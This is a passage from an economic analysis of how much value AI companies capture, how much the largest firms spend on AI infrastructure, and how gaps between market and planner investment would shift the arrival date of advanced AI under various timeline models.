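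The company's share is also smaller when measured by profit instead of revenue. If running the models costs half of the $20 billion in revenue, the company keeps $10 billion, and its share of the net value falls from 10 percent to about 5 percent. Part of that running cost is profit for cloud companies and chipmakers, so the share for the whole AI industry would be between those two figures.

The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that innovators kept only about 2 percent of the gains from new technology in the US in the second half of the twentieth century. (Brynjolfsson and colleagues give the figure as around 3 percent.) Nordhaus's estimate covers profits over many years, during which competitors copied most inventions. AI companies may end up with a similar share, but a ratio from the industry's first few years isn't enough to establish that.

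Even so, the difference between 10 and 2 percent matters to a planner. If companies keep 10 percent of the value created by the last dollar invested, the planner wants less investment only if that dollar does more than $9 of harm to others. If they keep 2 percent, the harm must exceed $49. Both figures assume that the last dollar is like the average one and that none of the revenue comes from rivals' customers, and both assumptions are doubtful.

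### Imitation and falling prices

Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked about losing every AI tool at once. A single company can't charge for the full value people place on AI, because its customers can switch to a competitor. The March respondents used 2.6 AI products on average, and users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude did not differ significantly in how much they valued AI. The products seem to be close substitutes for many consumers. A user who would have to be paid $124 to give up AI may therefore refuse to pay $20 for one brand.

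Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, add to this pressure. Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, calculated in December 2026 that the best of them trailed the best closed models by about three months. Any cloud company can sell access to an open-weight model without paying to train it, so competition pushes the price toward the cost of running the model. Suppose a lab spends $1 billion to train a model and can charge more than the running cost only until an open equivalent appears. To recover the $1 billion, it must earn about $333 million a month above running costs if its lead is three months, or about $83 million a month if its lead is a year.

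One way to catch up is distillation, or training a model on the answers of a stronger one. The imitator can buy the answers as an ordinary customer. In 2023, Stanford researchers built a small chatbot called Alpaca for less than $600 by training an existing Meta model on 52,000 examples from an OpenAI model. Such a copy acquires only some of the original's abilities, and labs can try to block customers who collect answers in bulk. But distillation costs so little that the original developer has reason to expect imitation.

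The price of a fixed level of AI ability has fallen fast. According to Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025*, matching GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, on a standard knowledge test cost $20 per million tokens (short pieces of text) in November 2022 and 7 cents in October 2024, a 280-fold fall.

Part of such a fall comes from better chips and more efficient models, which lower costs. Only the part that comes from thinner margins lowers the share of value that companies keep. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports, for example, that Meta expects to make its AI agent Muse more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. Meta could keep much of the saving if it alone managed this, but if its rivals did too, competition would probably force them all to pass most of it on to users.

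Imitation hasn't removed all of the labs' pricing power. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) summarizes the company's stock market prospectus, which shows revenue of less than 70 cents for each dollar of computing costs in late 2025. By the second quarter of 2026, revenue was $11.6 billion against $5.6 billion of computing costs, or about $2.08 per dollar. That would be hard to explain if open-weight models had already pushed prices down to running costs. Business customers apparently pay a good deal for the newest model, or for one they trust and have built into their software. A three-month lag on benchmarks may also understate the lag in everyday usefulness.

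### Who along the supply chain gets paid

Customers pay AI labs, which pay cloud companies, which in turn pay chipmakers. The table compares profits at each stage. The figures for Amazon's cloud business and for Nvidia, which makes most AI chips, come from their published accounts and are older than those for the labs.

| Company | Period | Revenue | Operating profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2025 | $13.1 billion | −$20.9 billion |
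| OpenAI | third quarter of 2026 | $10 billion | −$10.9 billion |
| Anthropic | first half of 2026 | $16.3 billion | $1.6 billion (adjusted) |
| Amazon's cloud business | 2024 | $108 billion | $40 billion |
| Nvidia | year to January 2025 | $130 billion | $81 billion |

Nvidia kept 62 percent of its revenue as operating profit. Amazon's cloud business kept 37 percent, though much of that business has little to do with AI. Anthropic kept 10 percent before subtracting share-based pay and some other items. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz 2026) cites an early figure of 11 percent for the third quarter. OpenAI's losses exceeded its revenue.

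The two labs' margins are not fully comparable. Anthropic counts everything that customers pay for its models through cloud partners as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales. If a customer pays $100, the cloud partner keeps $30, and the lab makes a profit of $10, the lab's margin is 10 percent by Anthropic's method and 14 percent by OpenAI's.

According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, which relies on press reports of OpenAI's audited accounts, OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025 and paid close to half of it to Microsoft. The payments to Microsoft exceeded OpenAI's revenue from all its customers, and investors covered the shortfall.

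High profits at suppliers therefore don't establish that the AI industry keeps a large share of what AI is worth to users. Some of these profits come from investors' money that labs pay to chipmakers, and they will last only if customers eventually pay enough to replace that money.

Suppliers' margins also affect how much computing power labs buy. Suppose a chip sells for $100 and costs $40 to make. A lab would reject a use worth $70, but a planner would accept it because society gives up only $40 of resources. Market power at one stage can thus lead to too little computing even if labs make no profit. However, a high price does less damage while chip factories are running at full capacity, because a planner couldn't immediately produce more chips either, and the price helps direct existing chips to their most valuable uses.

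*GATE*'s research wedge discounts the returns on research but not on chips. These margins partly support that choice, since chip and cloud companies keep more of their revenue than the labs that do the research. But the cloud companies' returns on their newest data centers are still uncertain. Google spreads the cost of its servers over six years, while Wachter and Wachter assume that AI equipment lasts four. For $100 billion of servers, the yearly cost is about $17 billion over six years and $25 billion over four, so a cloud company that overestimates how long its equipment will last will overstate its profits at first and have to record the remaining cost later.

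### What the largest companies spend

Wachter and Wachter collect figures on the capital expenditure of the five US companies that build most of the AI infrastructure. The total was about $150 billion in both 2022 and 2023, rose to $226 billion in 2024, and reached $381 billion in 2025. In June 2026 they expected $755 billion for the year. Newer forecasts are a little higher. For 2026, the table uses the June figure for Oracle and Fitzgerald's October update for the other four companies.

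| Company | 2025 | 2026 forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $132 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet (Google) | $91 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $65 billion | $170 billion |
| Meta | $72 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Oracle | $21 billion | $65 billion |
| Total | $381 billion | $785–805 billion |

The total has slightly more than doubled, but this exaggerates the growth because Microsoft's and Oracle's 2025 figures cover accounting years that ended in mid-2025. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) gives a different total for five companies, up to $828 billion, because it includes SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, instead of Oracle. All six companies together would spend up to about $890 billion, which is less than 4 percent of the $25 trillion that *GATE*'s planner would spend in its first year.

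Not all of this money goes to AI. Amazon spent $78.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, of which $51.1 billion went to its cloud business, and cloud data centers also do plenty of computing unrelated to AI. Capital expenditure also leaves out much of what labs spend, so it can understate how much they invest. Anthropic's was only $482 million in the first half of 2026, because the company rents most of its computing power.

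Companies have already committed much of their spending for the next few years. The five companies in the table have committed more than $3 trillion to data centers, leases and energy, according to *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026). Alphabet alone has $924 billion of future purchase commitments and another $152 billion of leases and similar obligations. Anthropic has contracts for $630 billion of computing and cannot cancel about 70 percent of that amount. These sums should not be added together, because a cloud company may order chips to fulfill a lab's contract.

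The spending now uses most of the cash the companies' other businesses produce. Over the 12 months to September 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta had $62 billion left after capital expenditure, compared with $209 billion a year earlier. In the third quarter, only Microsoft had any left. In January, Aldasoro and colleagues expected that companies would have to fund more of the build-out with debt, increasingly from private lenders. All four still expect to spend more in 2027, and Fitzgerald thinks their spending will probably reach $1 trillion.

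### What the spending implies about productivity

Wachter and Wachter use these figures to infer how productive companies must think AI has become. They model an AI sector whose output depends on its productivity z and its capital K:

output = z^(2/3) × K^(1/3)

Companies add capital until another unit would no longer cover its cost. In this model, the amount of capital they want is proportional to productivity, z, so if z rises by a factor G, they want G times as much capital.

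Wachter and Wachter assume that the $155 billion of spending in 2022 only replaced worn-out equipment. If a quarter of the equipment wears out each year, the companies owned $155 billion/0.25, or $620 billion, of it. Total investment from 2024 to 2027, in billions of dollars, is then

620 × [0.25 + (G − 1) + 3 × 0.25 × G]

The first term inside the brackets is the cost of replacing a quarter of the old equipment, G − 1 is the expansion, and the last term is the cost of replacing a quarter of the larger stock in each of the next three years. Wachter and Wachter put total investment at $2,452 billion, which makes G about 2.7. Companies that invest this much without expecting to lose money must believe that AI has raised the sector's productivity by a factor of at least 2.7.

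The newer forecasts for 2026 barely change this number. A larger uncertainty is the $1,090 billion for 2027, which makes up 44 percent of the total. Wachter and Wachter had to estimate it because no company had issued formal guidance for that year. The same formula would also give a different factor, about 4.4, if half of the 2022 spending had nothing to do with AI and continued at the same level.

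The sector produced only about 3 percent of output before the boom, so a 2.7-fold rise adds about 5 percentage points to economic growth by 2030. The spending implies only this increase. Wachter and Wachter get their much higher figures of 20 and 58 points by adding one and two more jumps of the same size, respectively. They give each jump an even chance because nobody knows how likely it is.

They also assume that companies don't invest to take business from one another. If competition makes companies spend 1.5 times what AI justifies, as in the BIS baseline, dividing the $2,452 billion by 1.5 lowers G from 2.7 to 1.9. If they spend three times what AI justifies, G falls to 1.2. So the same investment could reflect a belief that productivity has nearly tripled or risen by a fifth.

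Wachter and Wachter respond to this objection by repeating the calculation for each company as though it expected to be the only survivor. The factors range from 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle, so the implied productivity gain is still large. But the calculation doesn't remove the effect of rivalry. If five equal companies share a market and each expects to take it all, each might want about five times its present capacity even if productivity stayed the same. Oracle's high factor may likewise reflect a small company's hope of gaining on larger ones.

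They acknowledge that the true factor could also be higher than 2.7. Cautious managers may invest less than AI's productivity justifies, and so may companies that want to protect a monopoly.

### Accounts that fit opposite conclusions

A company's profits, like its spending, don't show whether it has built too much. The table shows two imaginary AI industries with the same sales, costs and losses. In one, competition has passed nearly all the value on to users, while the other has built more than users need.

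| Billions of dollars a year | Value passed on | Overbuilding |
|---|---|---|
| What AI is worth to users | 600 | 160 |
| What users pay | 150 | 150 |
| What AI costs to provide | 200 | 200 |
| Industry's profit or loss | −50 | −50 |
| Net gain to society | +400 | −40 |

An investor would regret putting money into either industry, but a planner would be glad the first exists and would want to shrink the second. OpenAI's losses and the fall in the cloud companies' cash flow could occur in either industry. Share prices don't resolve which one applies, because they reflect what owners expect to receive and leave out gains to users.

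The Stanford surveys make pure overbuilding less plausible, because consumers seem to get far more from AI than they pay. But the surveys measure the average value of all existing use. Whether companies should build another data center depends on the value of the additional use it allows, which could be small even if people would hate to lose AI. Half of users would give up every AI tool if paid about $11 a month, so many of them would probably gain little from more of it.

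Revenue growth offers some evidence about business stealing. By Sacra's figures, Anthropic's revenue rose from $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $17.0 billion in the third, while OpenAI's rose from about $6.7 billion to $10 billion. Their combined revenue grew by 48 percent, and since both companies grew, neither can have gained mainly at the other's expense. They may still have taken sales from smaller labs or older software companies, which would also be business stealing. Growth may have slowed later in the year, at least at OpenAI. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports no increase in annualized revenue over two months and quarterly revenue nearly 20 percent below the company's plan.

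Better data, such as on the price elasticity of demand, could help distinguish between these explanations. The BIS estimates of overinvestment also depend on this elasticity. Labs change their prices often enough for researchers to measure it if the labs published usage figures, though customers may take years to find new uses.

Rental prices for computing power would also help, particularly for chips that are several years old. If final customers keep data centers busy at prices that cover the full cost of building and running them, the capacity is worth at least what it cost, even if the labs in between make no profit. The demand has to come from final customers because a data center filled by a lab spending its investors' money could look just as successful.

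Surveys could measure business stealing more directly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could ask users how much they would have to be paid to give up one company's newest model while keeping all the others. Suppose the average answer is $2 a month, and rivals would earn an extra $5 a month in profit from each user who switched to them. Launching the model would then give each user $2 a month and cost rivals $5, so the company's profit per user would be $3 more than the gain to society. If the two numbers were reversed, its profit would be $3 less than the gain to society. For a given model, the comparison would show whether the profit taken from rivals is larger than the value its maker fails to collect, though it leaves out knowledge spillovers and harm to outsiders.

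## How an investment gap moves the date of advanced AI

A gap of hundreds of billions of dollars between market and planner investment may move the date of advanced AI by only a few months. Spending buys computing power, and the computing power behind the leading AI systems already grows several-fold a year. A measured gap would therefore not by itself show when advanced AI arrives.

### From a ratio to a date

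Suppose AI reaches some milestone, such as automating all AI research, once the leading project has a fixed amount E* of effective compute. The project has E₀ today, and this amount grows by a factor G every year. The wait T satisfies

E₀ × G^T = E*,  so  T = ln(E*/E₀) / ln(G)

Now multiply spending by m for good. If 1 percent more spending gives the leading system ε percent more effective compute, the project has m^ε times as much at every date. The new wait T′ satisfies

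m^ε × E₀ × G^T′ = E*,  so  T − T′ = ε ln(m) / ln(G)

Extra spending brings the milestone forward by the same amount of time whether the milestone is two years away or ten, because it gives the project a head start on growth that would have happened anyway. Each doubling of spending also brings the date forward by the same amount, about five months if G is 5 and ε is 1.

The table applies the formula to three ratios, with ε at 1. In the BIS baseline, firms spend 1.5 times the efficient amount. A ratio of 2.5 is close to the largest research shortfall in Jones and Williams's main example. The last ratio compares the $25 trillion that *GATE*'s planner spends in 2025 with the roughly $0.4 trillion of actual capital expenditure by the five largest builders. These conversions are new calculations and don't come from the models behind the ratios.

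| Spending multiplied by | G = 2.5 | G = 5 | G = 13 | G = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 5 months | 3 months | 2 months | 1.4 months |
| 2.5 | 12 months | 7 months | 4 months | 3 months |
| 62.5 | 4.5 years | 2.6 years | 1.6 years | 1.2 years |

### How fast effective compute grows

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for the leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Spending on a training run has grown 3.5-fold a year, and the performance a dollar of chips buys has grown about 1.49-fold a year. Together these imply 5.2-fold annual growth in compute, close to the fivefold estimate. G = 5 therefore describes growth in computing power alone.

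Better algorithms also raise G, but estimates of how much vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a range of two to six times a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which infers algorithmic progress from models' test results and training compute, has a central estimate of six and a range from one (no progress) to 50. If compute grows fivefold and algorithms improve sixfold a year, G is 30, and a 1.5-fold spending gap moves the date by about six weeks.

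That answer assumes algorithms improve at the same speed whatever anyone spends. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume instead that algorithmic progress comes from experiments, which need chips. Let computing power grow by a factor g each year, and let algorithms eventually improve by k percent when compute for experiments rises by 1 percent. In their model, algorithms catch up with a change in compute within months, so G is g^(1+k) and ε is 1 + k. The formula becomes

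(1 + k) ln(m) / [(1 + k) ln(g)] = ln(m) / ln(g)

The contribution of algorithms cancels out, because the extra spending and the growth it is compared with both produce better algorithms as well as bigger training runs. If g is 5, a 1.5-fold investment gap again moves the date by three months, however fast algorithms improve.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) provides some evidence for this view. It attributes 88 percent of its estimated efficiency gains, measured in logarithms, to changes whose benefit depends on the scale of training, so much of what looks like progress over time may result from larger budgets. This makes G = 5 with ε = 1 a reasonable central case. The columns for 13 and 30 are better suited to a world in which algorithms improve regardless of spending. None of these cases covers a runaway in which AI improves its own algorithms without more chips, which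 Whitfill and colleagues rule out by assumption.

### Money that does not reach the leading system

Several factors can make ε less than 1. If ε is 0.5, every entry in the table halves, and a 1.5-fold investment gap moves the date by about six weeks when G = 5.

Rising prices are one reason extra spending can bring the milestone forward by less time. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the hourly price of AI chips had risen about 30 percent by May 2026 because supply was tight. If 50 percent more spending raised prices by 30 percent, it would buy only 15 percent more computing power, and the milestone would come one month sooner instead of three. The loss would be much larger for *GATE*'s planner. If 62.5 times the money bought ten times the chips, ε would be about 0.56 and the gain would fall from 2.6 years to 1.4.

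Construction also takes time. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt data center, which uses about as much power as a million US homes, takes about two years to build. Its *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives a similar figure for a major upgrade to a chip factory. A project decided on today can therefore do little to bring forward a milestone 18 months away.

A leading lab can get more computing power sooner by outbidding other users for existing chips. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-equipped AI developers together used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. The rest ran recommendation systems, smaller developers' models and much else. As long as a lab can buy computing power away from these other users, it can grow faster than the industry, and its own spending may have an ε near 1 even if the industry's does not.

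The reserve of computing power outside the leading labs won't last long. In Epoch AI's illustration, two labs together start with a fifth of the world's AI computing power, and their share grows by about a third each year. It doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80 percent within five. After that, the leading labs can grow only as fast as chip production allows.

### A higher level or a higher growth rate

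The formula applies when spending is higher by the same proportion every year. A change in the growth rate of spending has a different effect, because the gap in spending compounds.

If a milestone requires 1,000 times today's effective compute, and effective compute grows fivefold each year (G = 5), the wait is 4.3 years. Multiplying spending by 1.5 shortens it to 4.0 years. If G falls to 4 instead, the wait becomes 5.0 years, a delay of eight months. For a milestone that requires a million times today's effective compute, the 1.5-fold increase in spending still brings the date forward by three months, but the slower growth delays it by 17 months.

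Whitfill and colleagues forecast the "time horizon" of AI agents, which is the length of software task, measured in human working time, that an agent can finish with a given reliability. In their model, halving the growth rate of research compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon. They apply the model to OpenAI's spending plans, as reported in 2025, in which growth slows from about 2028. In this forecast, the slowdown delays AI that completes one-month tasks half the time from 2029 to 2033. For 80 percent reliability, the delay is seven years, because more of the progress has to happen after the slowdown begins.

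Adding research staff to the model changes the result little. If staff numbers keep growing at their past rate, halving compute growth lowers time-horizon growth by about 45 percent instead of 50. The slowdown in compute growth hadn't begun by late 2026. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, compute spending is growing threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic.

Most gaps between planner and market investment are differences in level. In Jones and Williams's model, for instance, the planner and the market settle at the same long-run growth rate. A race can make AI spending grow faster for a while, as companies devote a growing share of their cash and credit to it, but spending can't outgrow the economy indefinitely. Epoch AI calculates that once the leading labs have used up that reserve, quadrupling their compute every year would require AI capital expenditure to more than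 double annually, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027.

The same limit makes 2.6 years too high an estimate for *GATE*'s planner. G = 5 includes a 3.5-fold yearly rise in spending on training, and a planner already spending a quarter of world output can't sustain that for long. At the roughly $0.8 trillion that companies expected to spend in 2026, the gap also shrinks from 62.5-fold to 31-fold, which corresponds to 2.1 years.

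When G is lower, any remaining gap in level moves the date further. Epoch AI finds that labs have lengthened their training runs by a factor of about 1.4 a year, and expects this to end around 2027 because runs longer than about nine months aren't worthwhile. If runs stopped getting longer and labs didn't add extra chips to compensate, fivefold annual growth would fall to about 3.6-fold. A 1.5-fold gap would then move the date by nearly four months.

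### Three labs with half a planner's compute each

The formula depends on the leading project's resources, while the ratios from the BIS and other models cover a whole industry. Suppose three equal labs together spend 1.5 times what a planner would put into a single project. Each lab then has half the computing power of the planner's project. At G = 5 and ε = 1, the labs reach the milestone five months later than the planner would, even though they spend 50 percent more in total.

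Shared findings partly offset this loss, since each lab can use results from experiments that its rivals paid for. The next table assumes that doubling all research inputs eventually doubles the efficiency of algorithms, which is close to an estimate for OpenAI that Whitfill and colleagues use. Computing power and algorithmic efficiency each grow fivefold a year. All amounts are multiples of the planner's.

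| What the three labs share | Compute for training | Efficiency of algorithms | Effective compute | Date compared with the planner's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 5 months later |
| All findings, with a third of research duplicated | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2.6 months later |
| All findings, with no duplication | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 1 month later |

Even with perfect sharing, the labs stay slightly behind the planner, because they still train three similar models where the planner trains one. To get ahead in this example, they would have to pool their chips, or share everything without duplication and together spend more than about 1.7 times what the planner spends.

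The AI market is split among more developers than this. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the computing power of the five leading developers at the end of 2025. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.74 million Nvidia H100 chips, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's AI lab 1.00 million and SpaceX's AI lab 0.62 million. A single project with all 6.1 million would have about 3.5 times as much computing power as OpenAI. If it used the same share for research as OpenAI, it would be about nine months ahead at G = 5. A planner who spent a third less than the five labs combined would still be about six months ahead of OpenAI.

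These estimates are rough because DeepMind's true figure could be anywhere from 1.0 to 2.5 million. The comparison also assumes the planner would run only one project. If nobody knows which approach will work, separate labs may find the right one sooner, as the independent research programs do in Loury's patent race.

Markets can also pool compute without a planner. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data center with the equivalent of about 300,000 H100 chips, from the company that owns its rival xAI. When chips move from a trailing lab to the leading one, the leading project grows with no increase in total spending.

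### Gan's arrival formula

Effective compute at a single moment may be the wrong measure of progress if research accumulates. In Gan's model of an AI takeoff, a lab has to complete a fixed amount of research, and the date depends on how quickly it does so.

The pace of research equals the productivity of the current AI model multiplied by the square root of the computing power devoted to research. Quadrupling research compute therefore only doubles the pace. Because a lab's computing power doubles every six months, its square root doubles every year. Adding up the research over T months, and requiring the same total as on the 18-month path at full speed, gives

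2^(T/12) − 1 = √(x₀/x) × (2^(18/12) − 1)

Here x is the share of compute the lab uses for research and x₀ is the full-speed share, 50 percent. If the lab halves its share to 25 percent, the right side is 1.414 × 1.828, or 2.586. T is then 12 × log₂(3.586), which is 22.1 months, about four months longer than at full speed.

The conversion formula would give a delay of six months here, the time compute takes to double. Gan's delay is shorter because the takeoff is short. With a five-year takeoff, the delay would be 5.8 months.

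Changing the number of chips has the same effect as changing the research share, so the formula also applies to divided compute. A project that would take a planner 18 months would take 22.1 months at a lab with half the chips. If three labs would each take 18 months, one project with their combined research compute would finish in 12.5. Gan's case of labs that publish everything leaves out this gain because the pace of shared research there depends on the average of the labs' contributions, not their sum.

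### A boom and then a bust

A race can also bring spending forward, only for spending to fall later if disappointed investors stop funding AI. The multiplier m is then above 1 during the boom and below 1 afterwards, so the effect on the date of advanced AI depends on when the milestone would have come without the race.

In a simple example, chips lose 30 percent of their capacity each year, as in *GATE*. On a steady path, purchases of new computing power grow 2.5-fold a year, the current rate according to Epoch AI. On the other path, companies spend 1.5 times as much as on the steady path for two years, then halve their spending and keep it flat. A dollar still buys 49 percent more computing power each year.

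| Year | Computing power, steady path (today = 1) | Computing power, boom and bust |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 3.4 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 9.1 |
| 3 | 15.6 | 11.4 |
| 4 | 39 | 15.5 |
| 5 | 98 | 22 |

With the boom, a milestone that needs eight times today's computing power comes about five months earlier, but one that needs 20 times as much comes about a year and a half later. Computing power still grows every year of the bust, because new chips are better than the ones that wear out. Epoch AI makes the same point about flat spending, so it doesn't expect progress to stop.

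Better algorithms would shorten the delay. If they improved threefold a year throughout, the milestone that the steady path reaches in 3.3 years would come only about four months later. But a bust would probably slow algorithmic progress too. In the comments on a post by Benjamin Todd, one reader expects a bust to reduce the number of people entering the field. Another replies that share prices can crash without investment falling much, since the largest companies have other income.

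There are few estimates of how much compute a bust would remove. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws* suggests that it might leave the models of 2031 with as little as a third of the compute they would otherwise have, which at G = 5 is a delay of eight months. This figure is one person's guess, and the leading lab could lose less than the industry if it bought or rented cheap chips from companies that failed.

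Financing alone doesn't look likely to cause a bust soon. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (August 2026) concluded from a study of Anthropic's build-out that money was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth at the leading labs. In the BIS model, however, a bust becomes more likely the harder firms race, so competition that brings near-term milestones forward can also delay later ones.

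### Which way each assumption pushes

Replacing *GATE*'s planner with firms that keep only part of the value of their research delays advanced AI. With *GATE*'s own wedge, the delay is small. At a wedge of 10, research spending initially falls by 31 percent, but software progress slows by only about 5 percent. If compute grows fivefold and algorithms improve threefold a year, and the slowdown lasts throughout a nine-year wait for advanced AI, the delay is about two months. With the stronger version of the wedge, it could reach 1.3 years.

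A race between firms brings the date of advanced AI forward by about three months at the BIS baseline, and by eight months if firms spend three times the efficient amount. Both figures assume that the extra money goes to the leading project. Dividing it among rivals can cancel the speedup or even delay the date. Racing labs also shift chips from serving customers to research, which brings the date forward without any increase in spending.

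A planner who accounts for catastrophe may reach advanced AI later than either the firms or *GATE*'s planner. Under Gan's common rule, which counts only the labs' own losses, labs take 69 months, compared with 18 when they race. At G = 5, producing that 51-month delay through total spending alone would require cutting spending more than 900-fold. How labs use their chips can therefore affect the date far more than how many they buy. In Jones's model, a planner who faces a 2 percent yearly risk of extinction stops using advanced AI at once, so AI may never reach any later milestone.

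### What the timeline models assume

Most forecasts of advanced AI include neither a planner nor a market. Epoch AI's older *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, for example, extrapolates investment as an outside input. *GATE* is the exception, with a planner who spends $25 trillion in the first year. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) reports that *GATE*'s median settings give artificial general intelligence in 2034. That date isn't especially early despite the spending, because *GATE* also assumes that full automation needs an enormous amount of compute.

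The AI Futures Model uses assumed paths for the leading project's computing power and staff. In its December 2025 update, the AI Futures Project lowered the growth of both, which made the projected date at which AI can replace a lab's best programmers about a year later. This shift is larger than the effect of most gaps in the level of investment because the update changed growth rates, as does the slowdown that Whitfill and colleagues study.

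*A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, published by the evaluation organization METR in February 2026, assumes that computing power grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and more slowly afterwards, while software efficiency initially improves fivefold a year. Together, these make effective compute grow about 13-fold a year at first, so a 1.5-fold spending gap would move the date of advanced AI by only about two months if it didn't affect algorithmic progress. METR notes that its model, like the AI Futures Model, leaves out the feedback from economic growth to AI investment that *GATE* includes.

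Input paths based on past trends already reflect competition, because the companies that produced those trends were racing one another. Moving METR's date three months earlier to allow for a race would therefore count the race twice. To estimate the date under an efficient planner, one would have to start from a trend-based date and remove the effect of the race. The result would be later if the planner spends less, and possibly earlier if the planner also pools the labs' chips.

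Forecasters' dates also move for reasons unrelated to market structure. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. That change is several times the shift that a 1.5-fold gap in spending would cause, so nobody could detect such a gap by comparing two forecasters' dates.
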